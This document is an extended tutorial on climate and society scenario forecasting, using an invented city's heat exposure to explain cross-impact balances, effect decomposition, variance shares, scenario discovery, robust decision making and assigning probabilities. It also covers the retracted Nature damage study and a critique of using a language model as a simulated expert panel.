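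Ross warns against taking the 2.8 percent as a probability, because it depends on settings he chose for illustration. One setting stopped the factors from adjusting fully within each period, and without it most periods would have ended in the same state, with emissions on course for net zero. His three worlds also differed in both their scores and the size of their shocks, so nobody can tell which caused a difference between the worlds. He rules out presenting the pathways as an analysis of how a real economy adjusts over time.

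His shocks also act only on factors already in the table, so a war that nobody listed cannot occur in any run. For the city, the forecaster should go back to the short list of rare events, such as a five-day power failure or refugees from a war across the border, and estimate which scores each event would change and for how long.

Even without a shock, a society can spend years in a combination that fails the test while it changes from one state to another. In the German exercise, 2025 itself was such a combination. A forecaster can reasonably use the test to choose which futures to describe in detail, but not to rule out the others.

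### Whose scores?

The scores are opinions, and experts give them quickly. Schweizer and O'Neill's workshop participants gave 108 scores in an hour or less, or at most about 33 seconds for each. The two panels agreed about government but not about innovation. High innovation mainly made it easier to cut emissions in one panel's scores but not in the other's.

Interviews are slower and involve more interpretation. Lazurko and colleagues applied the method to the Red River Basin, which runs from the northern United States into Canada and suffers both floods and droughts. They interviewed 34 people about what would shape the basin by 2050 and reduced the answers to 15 drivers, covering society, ecology and government as well as the climate. Some interviewees gave scores directly, but when others described an influence in words, the researchers chose the number. They then took the doubtful scores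 to 11 experts. They acknowledge that their coding of the interviews introduced subjectivity.

Adding the scores assumes that a moderate influence equals two slight ones, but experts who answer "slight", "moderate" or "strong" have only put the influences in order. Ross and colleagues point this out, and conclude that the consistent scenarios reflect one panel's collective judgement rather than measured facts about the world. Multiplying every score by the same number does not change which scenarios are consistent, but stretching part of the scale can.

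With 30 dangerous days in the city, each result depends on comparing one influence with another, so only their order of strength matters. With 40 days, the exact weights matter too. Strong government in the rival but capable city then has one moderate influence in its favour and two slight ones against it, and these cancel only because a moderate influence is scored as 2 and a slight one as 1. If a moderate influence is really worth three slight ones, the city withstands the heat, but if it is worth one and a half, the city fails. The forecaster should report the tie as "too close to call".

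Lloyd and Schweizer (2014), in *Objectivity and a comparison of methodological scenario approaches for climate change research*, distinguish seven meanings of "objective" and argue that cross-impact balances are more objective than intuitive scenario writing. They are right if "more objective" means easier to check. Someone who writes four stories in a two-by-two matrix makes the same kind of judgement about trade, government and heat, but leaves no record of it. Although the −1 for heat in the city's table may be wrong, a reader can see it, disagree with it and find out in a minute whether a different score changes the result.

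### Asking a language model to be the panel

Experts cost money, and the number of scores needed rises quickly with the number of drivers. Fifteen drivers with three states each need 15 × 14 × 9 = 1,890 scores. In *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026), Andrew Ross and Alan Ross, who works at Google, got all of their scores from a language model. They had one model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, play five experts on Germany's energy transition, one each for policy, technology, infrastructure, society and the international context. They told the simulated experts to argue and not to agree too quickly. The panel chose the 15 drivers, defined their states and agreed on every score, with reasons.

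The panel also rated its confidence in each score from 1 to 5. Ross and Ross turned each rating into a margin of error, with a standard deviation of 0.2 for the most confident scores and 1.5 for the least. They then drew 10,000 versions of the table and ran each one forward to 2050. Additional simulated panels picked a preferred pathway and turned it into figures for energy models. The transcripts of the discussions total more than 250,000 words, and anyone can use them to look up why the panel gave a particular score.

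Ross and Ross say the process takes days, while human panels take months, and could help poorer countries that lack the money for expert workshops. It is also easy to repeat, so the city's forecaster could ask for the table ten times, with different experts on the panel, and see which scores change. But Ross and Ross didn't compare the model's scores with those of human experts. Five characters played by one model also share everything the model has learned, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between five people. The confidence ratings are weak evidence too, because nobody has checked whether the scores rated 5 are more accurate than those rated 1.

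Ross's study of shocks used the same table, which has one dominant stable outcome, with low emissions, a strong grid and plenty of investment. Germany's factors may really push that way, or the model may have absorbed many published scenarios in which the transition succeeds. We can't tell which from the transcripts, because a model can produce good reasons for a score either way.

Other researchers have started to test simulated experts. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) uses language models as panellists to estimate risks, mostly in cybersecurity, where the estimates can be compared with published benchmarks. It also repeats an earlier survey of experts on ice sheets. No such benchmark exists for how much a rival world would slow the spread of air conditioners in one city. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, says that some participants were concerned about the lack of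 evidence that simulated experts work, though there was also a strong desire to find out. It cites a study in which language models supplied starting estimates for statistical models. The estimates could be informative, but they differed between language models and favoured well-documented settings.

That bias towards well-documented settings is a serious problem for the use Ross and Ross hope for. A poor city with few published studies has the most to gain from a free panel, but the model's scores for it are also the most likely to reflect conditions elsewhere.

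The forecaster can still use a model as one more panellist. Two people who know the city should fill in the table separately before anyone sees the model's version. The forecaster then compares the three tables and marks the scores that differ by two points or have opposite signs. Trying the other value for each marked score takes a few minutes and shows whether a scenario appears or disappears. Most of the differences will change nothing, but in the city's table, lowering the score for the effect of open trade on cooling by one point adds a fourth society. The forecaster should spend the budget for real experts on that score, starting with someone who imports air conditioners.

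## Measuring how much of the result is due to climate

The city's forecaster now has six scenarios, made of three societies at two levels of heat, and can calculate exposure in each. The health department will want to know how much of any increase comes from the climate. To find out, the forecaster compares today with three versions of 2050. One changes only the climate, another changes only society, and the last changes both. The change then splits into three parts:

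total change = climate effect + society effect + interaction effect.

The climate effect is the change in the result when only the climate varies, and the society effect is the change when only society varies. The interaction effect is the rest of the total change, which arises only because climate and society change together.

### The split for one city

Today 1.2 million people without cooling go through 20 dangerous days a year, or 24 million person-days. Suppose 2050 has 40 dangerous days. The table gives the results in millions of person-days.

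| | Open | Rival but capable | Rival and poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| Only the climate changes | 48 | 48 | 48 |
| Only society changes | 12 | 31.5 | 56 |
| Both change | 24 | 63 | 112 |
| **Total change** | 0 | +39 | +88 |
| Climate effect | +24 | +24 | +24 |
| Society effect | −12 | +7.5 | +32 |
| Interaction effect | −12 | +7.5 | +32 |

A climate-only study reports only 48 million, whichever society the city becomes. In the rival and poor city, 1.6 million more people lack cooling than today. They would face 20 dangerous days a year even without further warming, which accounts for the society effect of 32 million. Warming adds another 20 days for each of them, which accounts for the interaction effect, also 32 million. The two effects are equal only because warming happens to double the number of dangerous days.

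In the open city, exposure in 2050 is the same as today, but without warming it would have halved, so the total alone doesn't show the harm from warming. The interaction is negative because 600,000 fewer people lack cooling, and each of them avoids the 20 extra days as well as the original 20.

### Who gets credit for the interaction

Warming causes either 27 or 64 percent of the rise in the poor city, depending on whether the forecaster changes climate or society first. If climate changes first, warming adds 24 million person-days and society adds 64 million. If society changes first, society adds 32 million and warming adds 56 million. Both calculations are correct, and they differ only in whether they count the interaction between the two as part of warming's effect or society's.

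Researchers often make this choice without mentioning it. Those who compare 2050 with the same future without further climate change attribute the whole interaction to climate, because society has changed in both. A climate-only study leaves the interaction out. Two teams could therefore use identical data for the poor city, with one reporting that warming adds 56 million person-days and the other 24 million.

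Some researchers divide the interaction among the drivers. *Projections of heatwave-attributable mortality under climate change and future population scenarios*, a study of China, adds three drivers (climate, population size and ageing) one at a time, repeats the calculation for every possible order and averages the results. For the poor city, this method attributes 40 million to climate and 48 million to society, or 45 and 55 percent. It treats the drivers evenly, but the shares add up to 100 percent, so a reader can't see that more than a third of the rise needed both climate and social change.

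The forecaster can avoid the choice by reporting each effect as a multiple. In the poor city, warming multiplies exposure by 2 and social change multiplies it by 2.33, so together they multiply it by 4.67. In the open city, the factors are 2 and 0.5, so exposure does not change. This method works because exposure is the number of people multiplied by the number of days. It fails when the outcome has a threshold, as when a power grid meets demand up to a limit and then collapses.

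The interaction matters little when changes are small. If both drivers rise by 10 percent, the total rises by 21 percent, and only 1 of those 21 points is interaction. If both double, the total rises by 300 percent, and 100 of those points are interaction. How the interaction is assigned to the drivers therefore matters most in forecasts for distant dates and fast-growing places.

### Heat around Lake Victoria and in Latin America

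The region around Lake Victoria in East Africa is such a place. Ramon, Heaviside and colleagues (2025), in *Projected population exposure to dangerous heat stress around Lake Victoria*, estimated how many people face dangerous heat on more than 5 percent of days, or about 18 days a year. In 2010 this was 1 million of the region's 101 million people. By 2085, under the highest emissions pathway, it would be up to 122 million of 279 million.

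Ramon and colleagues attribute 33 percent of the increase to climate, 2 percent to population and 66 percent to the interaction. (The figures add up to 101 because of rounding.) The population effect is tiny because hardly anywhere in the region was hot enough in the earlier climate. Nearly three times as many people would live there, but that raises the number exposed only from 1 million to about 3 million. Once the heat spreads, population growth matters a great deal, because it puts far more people in the newly dangerous places. One could truthfully say that climate change causes a third of the increase or 98 percent of it, depending on whether the interaction is counted. The paper reports all three parts, so readers can see where both figures come from.

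The researchers present their result as the upper end of what to expect, because the emissions pathway is extreme and their model simulates higher temperatures than weather stations in the region record. When they raised the threshold for dangerous heat by 2°C, the number of people exposed fell from 122 million to 71 million. Population matters about as much. They mainly used SSP5, in which the region has relatively few people. With the population of SSP4, the number exposed rises to 304 million, though the share exposed is about 44 percent in both cases.

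"Society" here means only the number of people and where they live, as in most of the health studies that Rohat reviewed. *Global and regional changes in exposure to extreme heat* uses the same three-part split and also leaves out vulnerability, so neither study can show whether people will be better protected.

The choice of measure also affects the split. *Rising temperatures, shifting population* measures the share of time that the average child in China was exposed to heat between 1990 and 2020. Changes in where children lived account for 30 percent of the increase in exposure to strong heat and changes in the heat for 70 percent, which leaves almost nothing for the interaction. For heat that was at least moderate, the shares are 25 and 62 percent, with 13 percent left over. An average does not rise just because there are more children, so this measure excludes population growth, which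 produced most of the interaction around Lake Victoria.

Heat deaths also depend on the age of the population, because old people are much more likely to die in the heat. *Future temperature-related mortality in Latin American cities under climate change* (Bakhtsiyarava, Kephart and colleagues, 2025) projects deaths in 326 cities for 2045–2054. With the highest emissions, the share of all deaths due to heat would rise from 0.87 to 2.06 percent. The paper also reports that changes in age structure will raise the rate of heat deaths per person by 176 percent, even with moderate warming.

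The 176 percent probably includes the effects of warming and its interaction with ageing, as well as ageing itself, because the team changed both the population's age structure and the temperature in the run that represents ageing. An older population has more deaths of every kind, which raises the rate of heat deaths but has less effect on heat's share of all deaths. Bakhtsiyarava and colleagues let death rates at each age fall as health improves, but assumed that people of a given age would remain as sensitive to heat as they were in 2002–2015. A forecaster who expects air conditioning to spread would have to add its effect separately.

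### When warming changes society

The three-part split treats climate and society as separate, but warming could also change society. Suppose heat damages the economy of the rival but capable city, and 60 percent of residents can afford cooling in 2050 instead of 65 percent. About 1.7 million people would then lack cooling instead of 1.6 million, which adds more than 5 million person-days at 40 dangerous days a year. This increase would fall under the society effect, although warming caused it. To include warming's effect on society, a forecaster needs an estimate of how much warming lowers incomes.

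Economists usually estimate this from past weather. They collect decades of data on temperature and economic growth and ask whether a country grows more slowly in years that are hotter than its usual. In its simplest form, the equation is

growth(i, t) = a(i) + b(t) + f(temperature(i, t)) + error.

Here i is the country and t the year. The term a(i) allows for the country's usual growth, b(t) allows for events that affected the whole world that year, and f is the effect of temperature, which the economists want to estimate. They then put the temperatures from a climate model into f and calculate how much slower the economy would grow in each future year. In 2011 Hulme criticised an early study of this kind by Dell, Jones and Olken.

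The method requires the large assumption that a lasting change in climate has the same effect as a short-run change in the weather. *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States* (2025) explains that Burke, Hsiang and Miguel made this assumption in their influential 2015 projections. Farmers who lose a crop in one hot year may switch crops if every year is hot, which would make the long-run damage smaller. But the damage could also be larger, because twenty hot years could empty a reservoir that a single hot year may barely affect.

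Researchers also disagree about how long the damage lasts. With a level effect, warming lowers output once, and the economy then grows at its old rate. With a growth effect, the economy grows more slowly for as long as the heat persists. A level effect of 2 percent is still 2 percent after 80 years. But if warming cuts growth from 2.0 to 1.8 percent a year, output is 5 percent lower after 26 years and 15 percent lower after 80. Recent studies often find an intermediate effect, in which growth slows for a limited period.

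These choices explain much of the spread in published estimates. For 3°C of warming, Barrage and Nordhaus put the loss at 3.1 percent of world output, while Howard and Sterner's review gives 7.1 to 12.6 percent. *Die Kosten des Klimawandels* (Auffhammer, Schwarze and Seneviratne 2026) discusses a study by Bilal and Känzig that puts the loss at about half of world output by 2100. Bilal and Känzig used the average temperature of the whole planet instead of each country's own, and argue that a hot year worldwide brings more extreme weather. They estimate a loss of 26 percent per degree, compared with 3 percent when they used local temperature. But all countries share the same global temperature in a given year, so researchers can't compare a hot country with a cool one in that year, and it is harder to rule out other world events as the cause.

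In November 2026, Fillon, Linsenmeier and Wagner found in *Climate shift uncertainty and economic damages* that most projections of economic damage add the same warming to every day of the year, although some seasons will warm more than others. Correcting this lowers projected yearly growth at mid-century by a further 0.052 percentage points, which makes the damage about 16 percent larger.

### What "percent lower income" means

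The baseline in all these studies is a future without further warming, not today's economy. Science Media Center Germany's *Was kostet der Klimawandel?* (2026), a fact sheet for journalists, gives an example in which damage of 20 percent builds up over 80 years. An economy that would grow by 2 percent a year without further climate change would end up 290 percent larger than today instead of 390 percent larger.

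The growth in this example is an assumption. According to the fact sheet, the studies take growth rates from existing scenarios such as the SSPs and do not investigate whether or how fast economies will grow. Some poor countries could end up poorer than they are now. Burke, Hsiang and Miguel projected this for some countries by 2100, though they assumed a level of emissions that now looks implausible.

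Damage in dollars depends even more on the assumed growth. A loss of 10 percent is twice as many dollars if the economy is twice as large, so measuring damage in dollars attributes all of the extra loss to climate, though it results from warming and growth together. A forecaster comparing two dollar figures should check the size of the economy assumed in each before concluding that one study projects worse damage from warming.

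### The retracted Nature paper

Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz published the 19 percent estimate in *The economic commitment of climate change* (*Nature*, April 2024). They used data from more than 1,600 regions instead of whole countries, and estimated how long weather's effects on growth had lasted instead of assuming a duration. The Potsdam Institute, where they worked, gave the baseline only in a picture caption in its press release, *38 trillion dollars in damages each year* (2024).

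In August 2025, *Nature* published two critiques. Tom Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Solomon Hsiang had recalculated the result while leaving out one country at a time, and removing most countries made little difference, according to the Daily Herald. Without Uzbekistan, however, the projected loss fell from 19 to 6 percent by 2050 and from 62 to 23 percent by 2100, according to EHN's *Data glitch in Uzbek GDP skews major climate damage forecast*. The data showed the country's output falling by almost 90 percent in 2000 and recovering about a decade later, but neither happened. Potsdam Institute's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025) traces the error to converting the 1995–1999 figures at market exchange rates instead of rates that reflect what money buys.

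The other critique was about uncertainty. Schötz (2025), in *Matters Arising*, pointed out that the 2024 team had treated regions of the same country as if each supplied separate evidence. In fact, the parts of their growth that the model could not explain rose and fell together, with an average correlation of 0.65. (A correlation of 0 would mean no connection and 1 would mean perfect copies.) There were about 20 regions per country. The information in n equally correlated observations, when the aim is to estimate their average, is worth that of

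n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones, where ρ is the correlation. With 20 regions and a correlation of 0.65, the result is 1.5. Splitting a country into 20 regions therefore adds much less evidence than it seems to. When Schötz allowed for this, the results were no longer statistically significant. The year in which high and low emissions produce clearly different damage moved from 2049 to some time after 2100.

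Kotz and his colleagues corrected the Uzbek data, added statistical controls and allowed for correlation between regions up to 500 kilometres apart. They then estimated a loss of 17 percent by mid-century, and the likely range widened from 11–29 percent to 6–31 percent. Their estimate of yearly damage fell from 38 to 32 trillion dollars because poorer regions now lost relatively more.

*Nature* retracted the paper on 3 December 2025 with the authors' agreement. Retraction Watch (2025) quotes the notice: "The authors acknowledge that these changes are too substantial for a correction". Schötz told Retraction Watch that the revision had not resolved his objections, because regions can share an economy even when they are far apart. Kotz and his colleagues answered that the correlations fade with distance.

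The retraction doesn't show that warming is harmless to the economy. Even the critics' lower estimates are large losses, and the figure without Uzbekistan is close to those of earlier studies. But a forecaster shouldn't treat 17 or 19 percent as settled. In the earlier example, where income would have grown from 100 to 167 in 26 years, the revised range of damage reduces the final income to between 115 and 157. Growth is even more uncertain, since at 1 to 3 percent a year the same income could reach 130 to 216 before any damage.

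### Dividing up the uncertainty

A three-part split explains one scenario at a time. A forecaster with many scenarios may also want to know which driver causes most of the difference among their results. Statisticians measure that difference by the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, and can divide it among the drivers.

This needs a weight for each scenario. We use 0.4 for the open society and 0.3 for each of the other two, and we treat 30 and 40 dangerous days as equally likely. These are the six results in millions of person-days.

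| | Open (0.4) | Rival but capable (0.3) | Rival and poor (0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 18 | 47 | 84 |
| 40 days | 24 | 63 | 112 |

The weighted mean is 54 million, and the variance is 1,098. Averaging over the two levels of heat within each society gives 21, 55 and 98 million. The variance of these three averages is 1,017, so society accounts for 92.6 percent of the total variance. Averaging across the societies at each level of heat gives 46.6 and 62.1 million. The variance of these two averages is 60, so climate accounts for 5.5 percent. The remaining 1.9 percent comes from the interaction between society and climate. Statisticians call these shares Sobol indices.

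Climate can matter a lot to the city even if its share of the variance is small, because variance shares measure what makes the scenarios differ from each other, and every scenario here is hotter than today. If all six scenarios had exactly 40 dangerous days, climate's share of the variance would be zero, even though warming would have doubled exposure in each of them. The health department should use the three-part split to learn how much harm warming does, and the variance shares to decide which uncertainty to investigate first.

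The shares also depend on the ranges that the forecaster chose.

| Dangerous days, equally likely | Society | Climate | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 or 40 | 92.6% | 5.5% | 1.9% |
| 25 or 50 | 69.7% | 22.5% | 7.7% |
| 20 or 60 | 50.6% | 36.7% | 12.7% |

The city is the same in every row, yet climate's share rises from 5.5 to 37 percent. The row for 25 to 50 days may be the fairest of the three, because that was the plausible range in the first ranking. But it counts only the two extremes. If every number of days between 25 and 50 is equally likely, climate's share drops from 22.5 to about 9 percent.

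The same problem affects society. Without the rival and poor city, climate's share in the top row would rise to 8 percent. A team that studies climate in detail but gives society two similar futures will find that climate explains most of the variance, and a team that does the reverse will find that society does. Readers can learn little from a published variance share without the ranges behind it. Forecasters should choose those ranges so that they would be about equally surprised if the real future fell outside any one of them.

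### Searching for the conditions that cause failure

Variance does not distinguish good surprises from bad ones, but planners mostly care about disasters. Scenario discovery starts from the bad outcomes and works back to their causes. Analysts run a model thousands of times with different combinations of inputs and mark each run as a success or a failure. An algorithm then searches for a short description of the conditions the failures share. *Scenario Discovery for Urban Planning* (2025) describes the purpose as finding the critical weaknesses of a plan.

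Analysts judge a description by three standards. Its density is the share of the runs it covers that are failures, and its coverage is the share of all failures that it includes. It should also be short enough for people to understand, since a list of twelve conditions could fit the failures perfectly but be too complicated to use in a meeting.

Suppose the city's cooling centres would be overwhelmed above 60 million person-days. Three of the six scenarios exceed that: the rival but capable city at 40 days, and the rival and poor city at both levels of heat. Any of three short descriptions might explain these failures.

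| Description | Scenarios covered | Of which failures | Density | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 dangerous days | 3 | 2 | 67% | 67% |
| Rival and poor society | 2 | 2 | 100% | 67% |
| Rival world politics | 4 | 3 | 75% | 100% |

The hot scenarios are the worst guide to failure. The department should worry most about a rival world, where every failure occurs, and about a poor city, which always fails. If the limit is 100 million person-days, however, only one scenario fails, and describing it correctly requires both the poor society and the 40 dangerous days. Climate matters more as the department asks about worse disasters.

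With six scenarios, a person can do this by hand. For thousands of runs, analysts often use the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM). It starts with a box that contains every run and trims a thin slice off one side, choosing the slice whose removal most increases the share of failures in the box. It repeats this until further trimming would lose too many failures. The edges of the final box are the conditions. When each run of a model takes hours, thousands of runs may take too long. *REDS* (2019) suggests training a machine-learning model to imitate the slow one and using the imitation to label many more cases quickly. In tests on simulations of an electricity grid and on 32 test functions, this approach found much better scenarios.

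Water planners were early users. In 2010, David Groves and Robert Lempert of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, described testing the long-term plan of the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplies water east of Los Angeles, against many possible futures. The plan could become very expensive when three things happened together: rainfall fell sharply, climate change cut imported water by more than expected, and less rain soaked into the ground to refill the aquifer. Climate was central to these failures, although the third condition also depends on how much land people pave. The analysts were studying adaptation to climate change, so a forecaster using their result should first check that population and demand were allowed to vary as widely as climate.

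In a 2021 study of water worldwide, Flannery Dolan and colleagues found a larger role for society. They linked a model of the global economy to a model of river flows and ran the combined model through a large set of futures. In many river basins, adjustments in trade and markets to scarcity added far more uncertainty to the economic results than the water supply did. Some basins even benefited from scarcity elsewhere because they could sell more food. The most damaging futures often mixed parts of different standard scenarios, so a planner who tested only the standard ones would have missed them.

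### Choosing a plan that works in most futures

After finding the failures, Groves and Lempert looked for ways to reduce them using robust decision making, a method developed at RAND for cases where people cannot agree on probabilities. Planners look for a strategy that performs acceptably in many futures, instead of the one that performs best in the future they consider most likely. They test a plan, use scenario discovery to find where it fails, improve it and test it again. Letting the water agency adjust its plan as conditions changed removed 72 percent of the most expensive outcomes. Recycling more water and storing more underground from the start, and adding further measures if shortages seemed likely, removed more than 80 percent.

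The invented city could compare two plans this way. The first subsidises air conditioners so that another 20 percent of residents can afford cooling, or, in the open city, everyone who still can't afford it. The second repairs the power grid so that 95 percent of those who can afford cooling have steady power.

| People who gain cooling | Open | Rival but capable | Rival and poor |
|---|---|---|---|
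| Subsidise air conditioners | 300,000 | 600,000 | 480,000 |
| Repair the grid | 130,000 | 230,000 | 700,000 |

Subsidies help more people than repairs in two of the societies. They help fewer in the poor city, because many of the new air conditioners would stand idle during power cuts. Planners often compare plans by regret, which is how much worse a plan does than the best one in the same future. The largest regret is 220,000 people for subsidies, in the poor city, and 370,000 for repairs, in the capable one. If the plans cost the same, subsidies are the safer choice. The city could switch money to the grid if power cuts become more common.

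The table leaves out heat because the number of dangerous days multiplies every entry equally. A hotter future makes both plans more valuable and could justify spending more on either, but it does not change which one is better. That depends on what kind of society the city becomes. Heat might determine whether other plans are worthwhile, such as a warning system that costs the same every year and pays for itself only above a certain number of dangerous days.

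Like the counts of consistent combinations, the share of a model's runs that fail is not a probability. Running more dry years would produce more failures without making drought more likely.

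## Giving probabilities and checking the finished forecast

A scenario becomes part of a forecast only when somebody decides how likely it is. The city's forecaster has given the three societies weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, but only to divide up the variance, and nobody has had to defend them. Now the health department asks for the chance that exposure in 2050 will pass 50 million person-days, because above that level it would need more cooling centres. The answer depends on the weights, and many scenario writers think nobody should assign them.

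### Whether scenarios should carry probabilities

When writers leave out the probabilities, readers supply their own. This happened with RCP8.5, the greenhouse gas pathway that preceded SSP5–8.5. According to Hausfather, Peters and Forster in *On the death of RCP8.5* (May 2026), researchers chose it to stand for roughly the 90th percentile of the scenarios without climate policy that existed at the time. Many people still presented it as "business as usual", partly because the energy modellers who built the scenarios and the climate scientists who used them communicated poorly. According to *Probabilistic Projections of Baseline 21st Century CO2 Emissions* (2019), readers without probabilities may take RCP8.5 for the most likely future, an extreme one, or something in between.

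People also often weight scenarios equally by default. *The Social Cost of Carbon* (Rennert, Prest and colleagues, 2021) describes how a US government working group assigned a one-fifth probability to each of five scenarios, although the scenarios' makers had given no probabilities. Researchers still mostly pick a few scenarios of interest or treat them all equally, according to *Quantifying Decarbonization Speed Across Climate Scenarios* (2026). Equal weighting is also a judgement about likelihood, and a poor one when the set includes a scenario chosen because it was extreme.

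The main argument against giving scenarios probabilities is that publishing a probability can change it. *The Scenario Culture* (2019) points out that a scenario's likelihood may depend on what decision makers do, and that the IPCC, as a body set up by governments, can influence the outcome through the scenarios themselves. If the IPCC gave a high-emissions path a 60 percent chance, governments might become alarmed and cut emissions, or decide that cutting them was hopeless.

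In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7*, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) give another reason for not assigning probabilities. They designed the newest set of emissions scenarios for climate models and attached no probabilities to it, because probabilistic projections require subjective judgements "that are not widely shared across the community". They ask only that each scenario be plausible, meaning that its likelihood is not negligible. But they dropped emissions as high as SSP5–8.5 as implausible and expect the highest and lowest scenarios to be less likely than those in between, so they have ranked the scenarios by likelihood without using numbers. They also judge plausibility as if climate change did no damage to society, an assumption that matters most for the hottest scenarios.

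Some decisions don't need probabilities. In *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) combined the five SSPs with different models of climate, damage and the cost of cutting emissions to make 100 possible futures. They found the best emissions policy for each future and tested every policy in all 100. The policy with the smallest maximum regret, the measure the city used to choose between air conditioners and the power grid, reaches full decarbonisation in 2050. The policy with the best average result, when every future is given an equal probability, reaches it nearly thirty years later. On average, emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon too much caused four times as much regret as emitting the same amount too little.

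This is a sensible way to choose a policy, but the worst cases largely determine the result, and most of those assume that warming permanently slows economic growth. Someone has to decide that such cases are likely enough to include. A health department also can't use the method to learn what to expect.

The objection that publishing a probability can change the outcome is strongest for governments choosing their own emissions. The city can't affect whether the world splits into blocs, so its forecaster can give that a probability and treat what the city controls, such as subsidies, as choices. Disagreement about the numbers is a reason to publish several people's estimates instead of none.

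The forecaster has to assign the probability to a group of futures, because a story as detailed as that of the rival and poor city has almost no chance of happening exactly as written. That group needs boundaries. For example, the world might count as "rival" if tariffs on imported air conditioners exceed 15 percent in 2050, and the city as "poor" if fewer than three-quarters of the households that can afford cooling have steady power.

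### Probabilities for population and income

Rennert and colleagues, led from the American research institute Resources for the Future, needed probabilities to estimate the social cost of carbon. This is the damage in dollars from emitting one more tonne of carbon dioxide, and US agencies have used it to judge regulations. The estimate has to run to 2300 because carbon dioxide stays in the air so long, but the SSPs stop in 2100.

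For population, the team started from the United Nations' method, in which a computer simulates births and deaths in each country at least a thousand times and the spread of results approximates a probability distribution. They extended it to 2300 and showed the first results to nine demographers, who thought the range for births was too narrow. The simulations gave only a 2.5 percent chance that women worldwide would average fewer than 1.66 children in 2300, and the demographers suggested 1.2 as a more plausible lower limit. The team widened the range and also treated migration as uncertain, whereas the UN had fixed it. In the median result, world population peaks at just over 10 billion late this century and falls to 7.5 billion by 2300. The 90 percent range for 2300 is 2.8 to 20.5 billion.

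For income, the team took 2,000 possible growth paths from a statistical model fitted to 113 countries' records since 1900, then interviewed ten growth experts by video for about two hours each. The experts first answered practice questions and saw the answers, so they could notice their own biases. They then answered eleven test questions to which the interviewers knew the answers, giving a best guess and a range that should contain the truth nine times out of ten. Next, each expert estimated average income in the rich countries of the OECD in 2050, 2100, 2200 and 2300, giving a median and the 1st, 5th, 95th and 99th percentiles. The team combined the experts' estimates once with equal weights and once with more weight for those who had done well on the test questions.

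The team dropped a few extreme paths from the model and changed the probabilities of the rest so that together they matched a blend of the model's range and the experts'. The experts' share of that blend rises linearly from zero in 2030 to 100 percent in 2200, reaching about 12 percent in 2050. A forecaster using the 2050 figures is therefore relying mostly on the historical record.

Most of the experts expected slower growth than in the past hundred years. The cause they named most often for very low growth was climate change, followed by world conflict; for very high growth, it was rapid technical progress. The team had asked them to forecast growth without further climate damage, to get a clean baseline, but several experts said they couldn't separate climate from the other causes in their low estimates. Anyone who subtracts climate damage from these income forecasts may therefore count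 some of it twice.

Ten other experts estimated emissions at several levels of income, allowing for the policies they expected. Their median estimates for 2050 under medium growth ranged from 15 to 45 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, from less than half of today's level to almost a third above it. In a simple climate model, the combined projections lead to median warming of nearly 2.6°C by 2100 and a roughly 20 percent chance of staying below 2°C.

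For almost the whole period, SSP1 and SSP5 have smaller populations than 95 percent of the simulations by Rennert and colleagues. Giving the five SSPs equal chances therefore puts 40 percent on population levels that the team considers less than 5 percent likely. The SSPs lean towards optimism on income. The team's median growth is only slightly above that of SSP3, and the SSPs cover little of the lower half of the team's range. This comparison used older SSP figures, which Riahi and van Vuuren have since replaced with ones that have lower incomes, so the gap may now be smaller.

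The SSPs are better in one respect because they tie births to schooling and income. Rennert and colleagues drew population and income independently, so their simulations can combine a rich world with the birth rates of a poor one.

Resources for the Future (2022) has published all 10,000 simulations. A forecaster working on a real city could calculate what share of them come closest to each society's population figure for the country, and compare those shares with the weights. For the invented city, this would check the weights only against population, because the simulations don't include trade blocs or power grids.

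### From three societies to one answer

Conditional forecasting replaces one hard question with several easier ones. It extends the sum that gave the chance of a failed harvest from a single assumption to all three societies:

P(X) = Σ P(society) × P(X | society).

There are equal chances of 30 and 40 dangerous days. The open city would have 18 million person-days of exposure with 30 dangerous days and 24 million with 40. The corresponding figures are 47 and 63 million for the rival but capable city, and 84 and 112 million for the rival and poor city.

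| | Open | Rival but capable | Rival and poor | Whole forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the society | 40% | 30% | 30% | 100% |
| Chance of more than 50 million | 0% | 50% | 100% | 45% |
| Chance of more than today's 24 million | 0% | 100% | 100% | 60% |

The middle row works out as 0.4 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.45.

Holding society fixed can make a forecast miss both a disaster and an improvement. A climate-only forecaster would multiply today's 1.2 million people without cooling by 30 or 40 days and get 36 or 48 million person-days of exposure. She would conclude that exposure can't exceed 50 million and is certain to rise above today's level. She would then advise the department not to plan for exposure above 50 million, which has nearly an even chance of happening, and to count on a rise that has a 40 percent chance of not happening.

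The 60 percent estimate is fragile because the open city with 40 dangerous days has exactly today's exposure, which the table counts as no rise. One more dangerous day in that case would lift the chance of a rise to 80 percent. A forecaster whose result falls exactly on the threshold should give both numbers, or use a threshold that matters to somebody.

The calculation also shows which information would change the forecast most. If the department learned how many dangerous days 2050 would have, the chance of passing 50 million would move from 45 percent to either 30 or 60 percent. If it learned which society the city would become, the chance would move to 0, 50 or 100 percent. This agrees with the variance shares, in which society accounted for most of the differences.

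Forecasters cannot yet check a probability for 2050, but they can check some older long-range forecasts. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, scores probabilities that experts gave in 1988 and 1997 for events up to 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists at forecasting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at forecasting changes to national borders. Expertise can therefore improve long-range probabilities, but it does not do so for every subject.

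### How a good story misleads

Describing the societies in detail makes them seem more likely than they are. Suppose the rival and poor city requires trade barriers, stalled schooling, a war across the border and a neglected power grid, and each has a 70 percent chance once the ones before it have happened. The chance of all four is 0.7⁴, or about 24 percent. Adding details to a story can't make it more probable, but readers often find the longer story more believable because its parts seem to explain one another.

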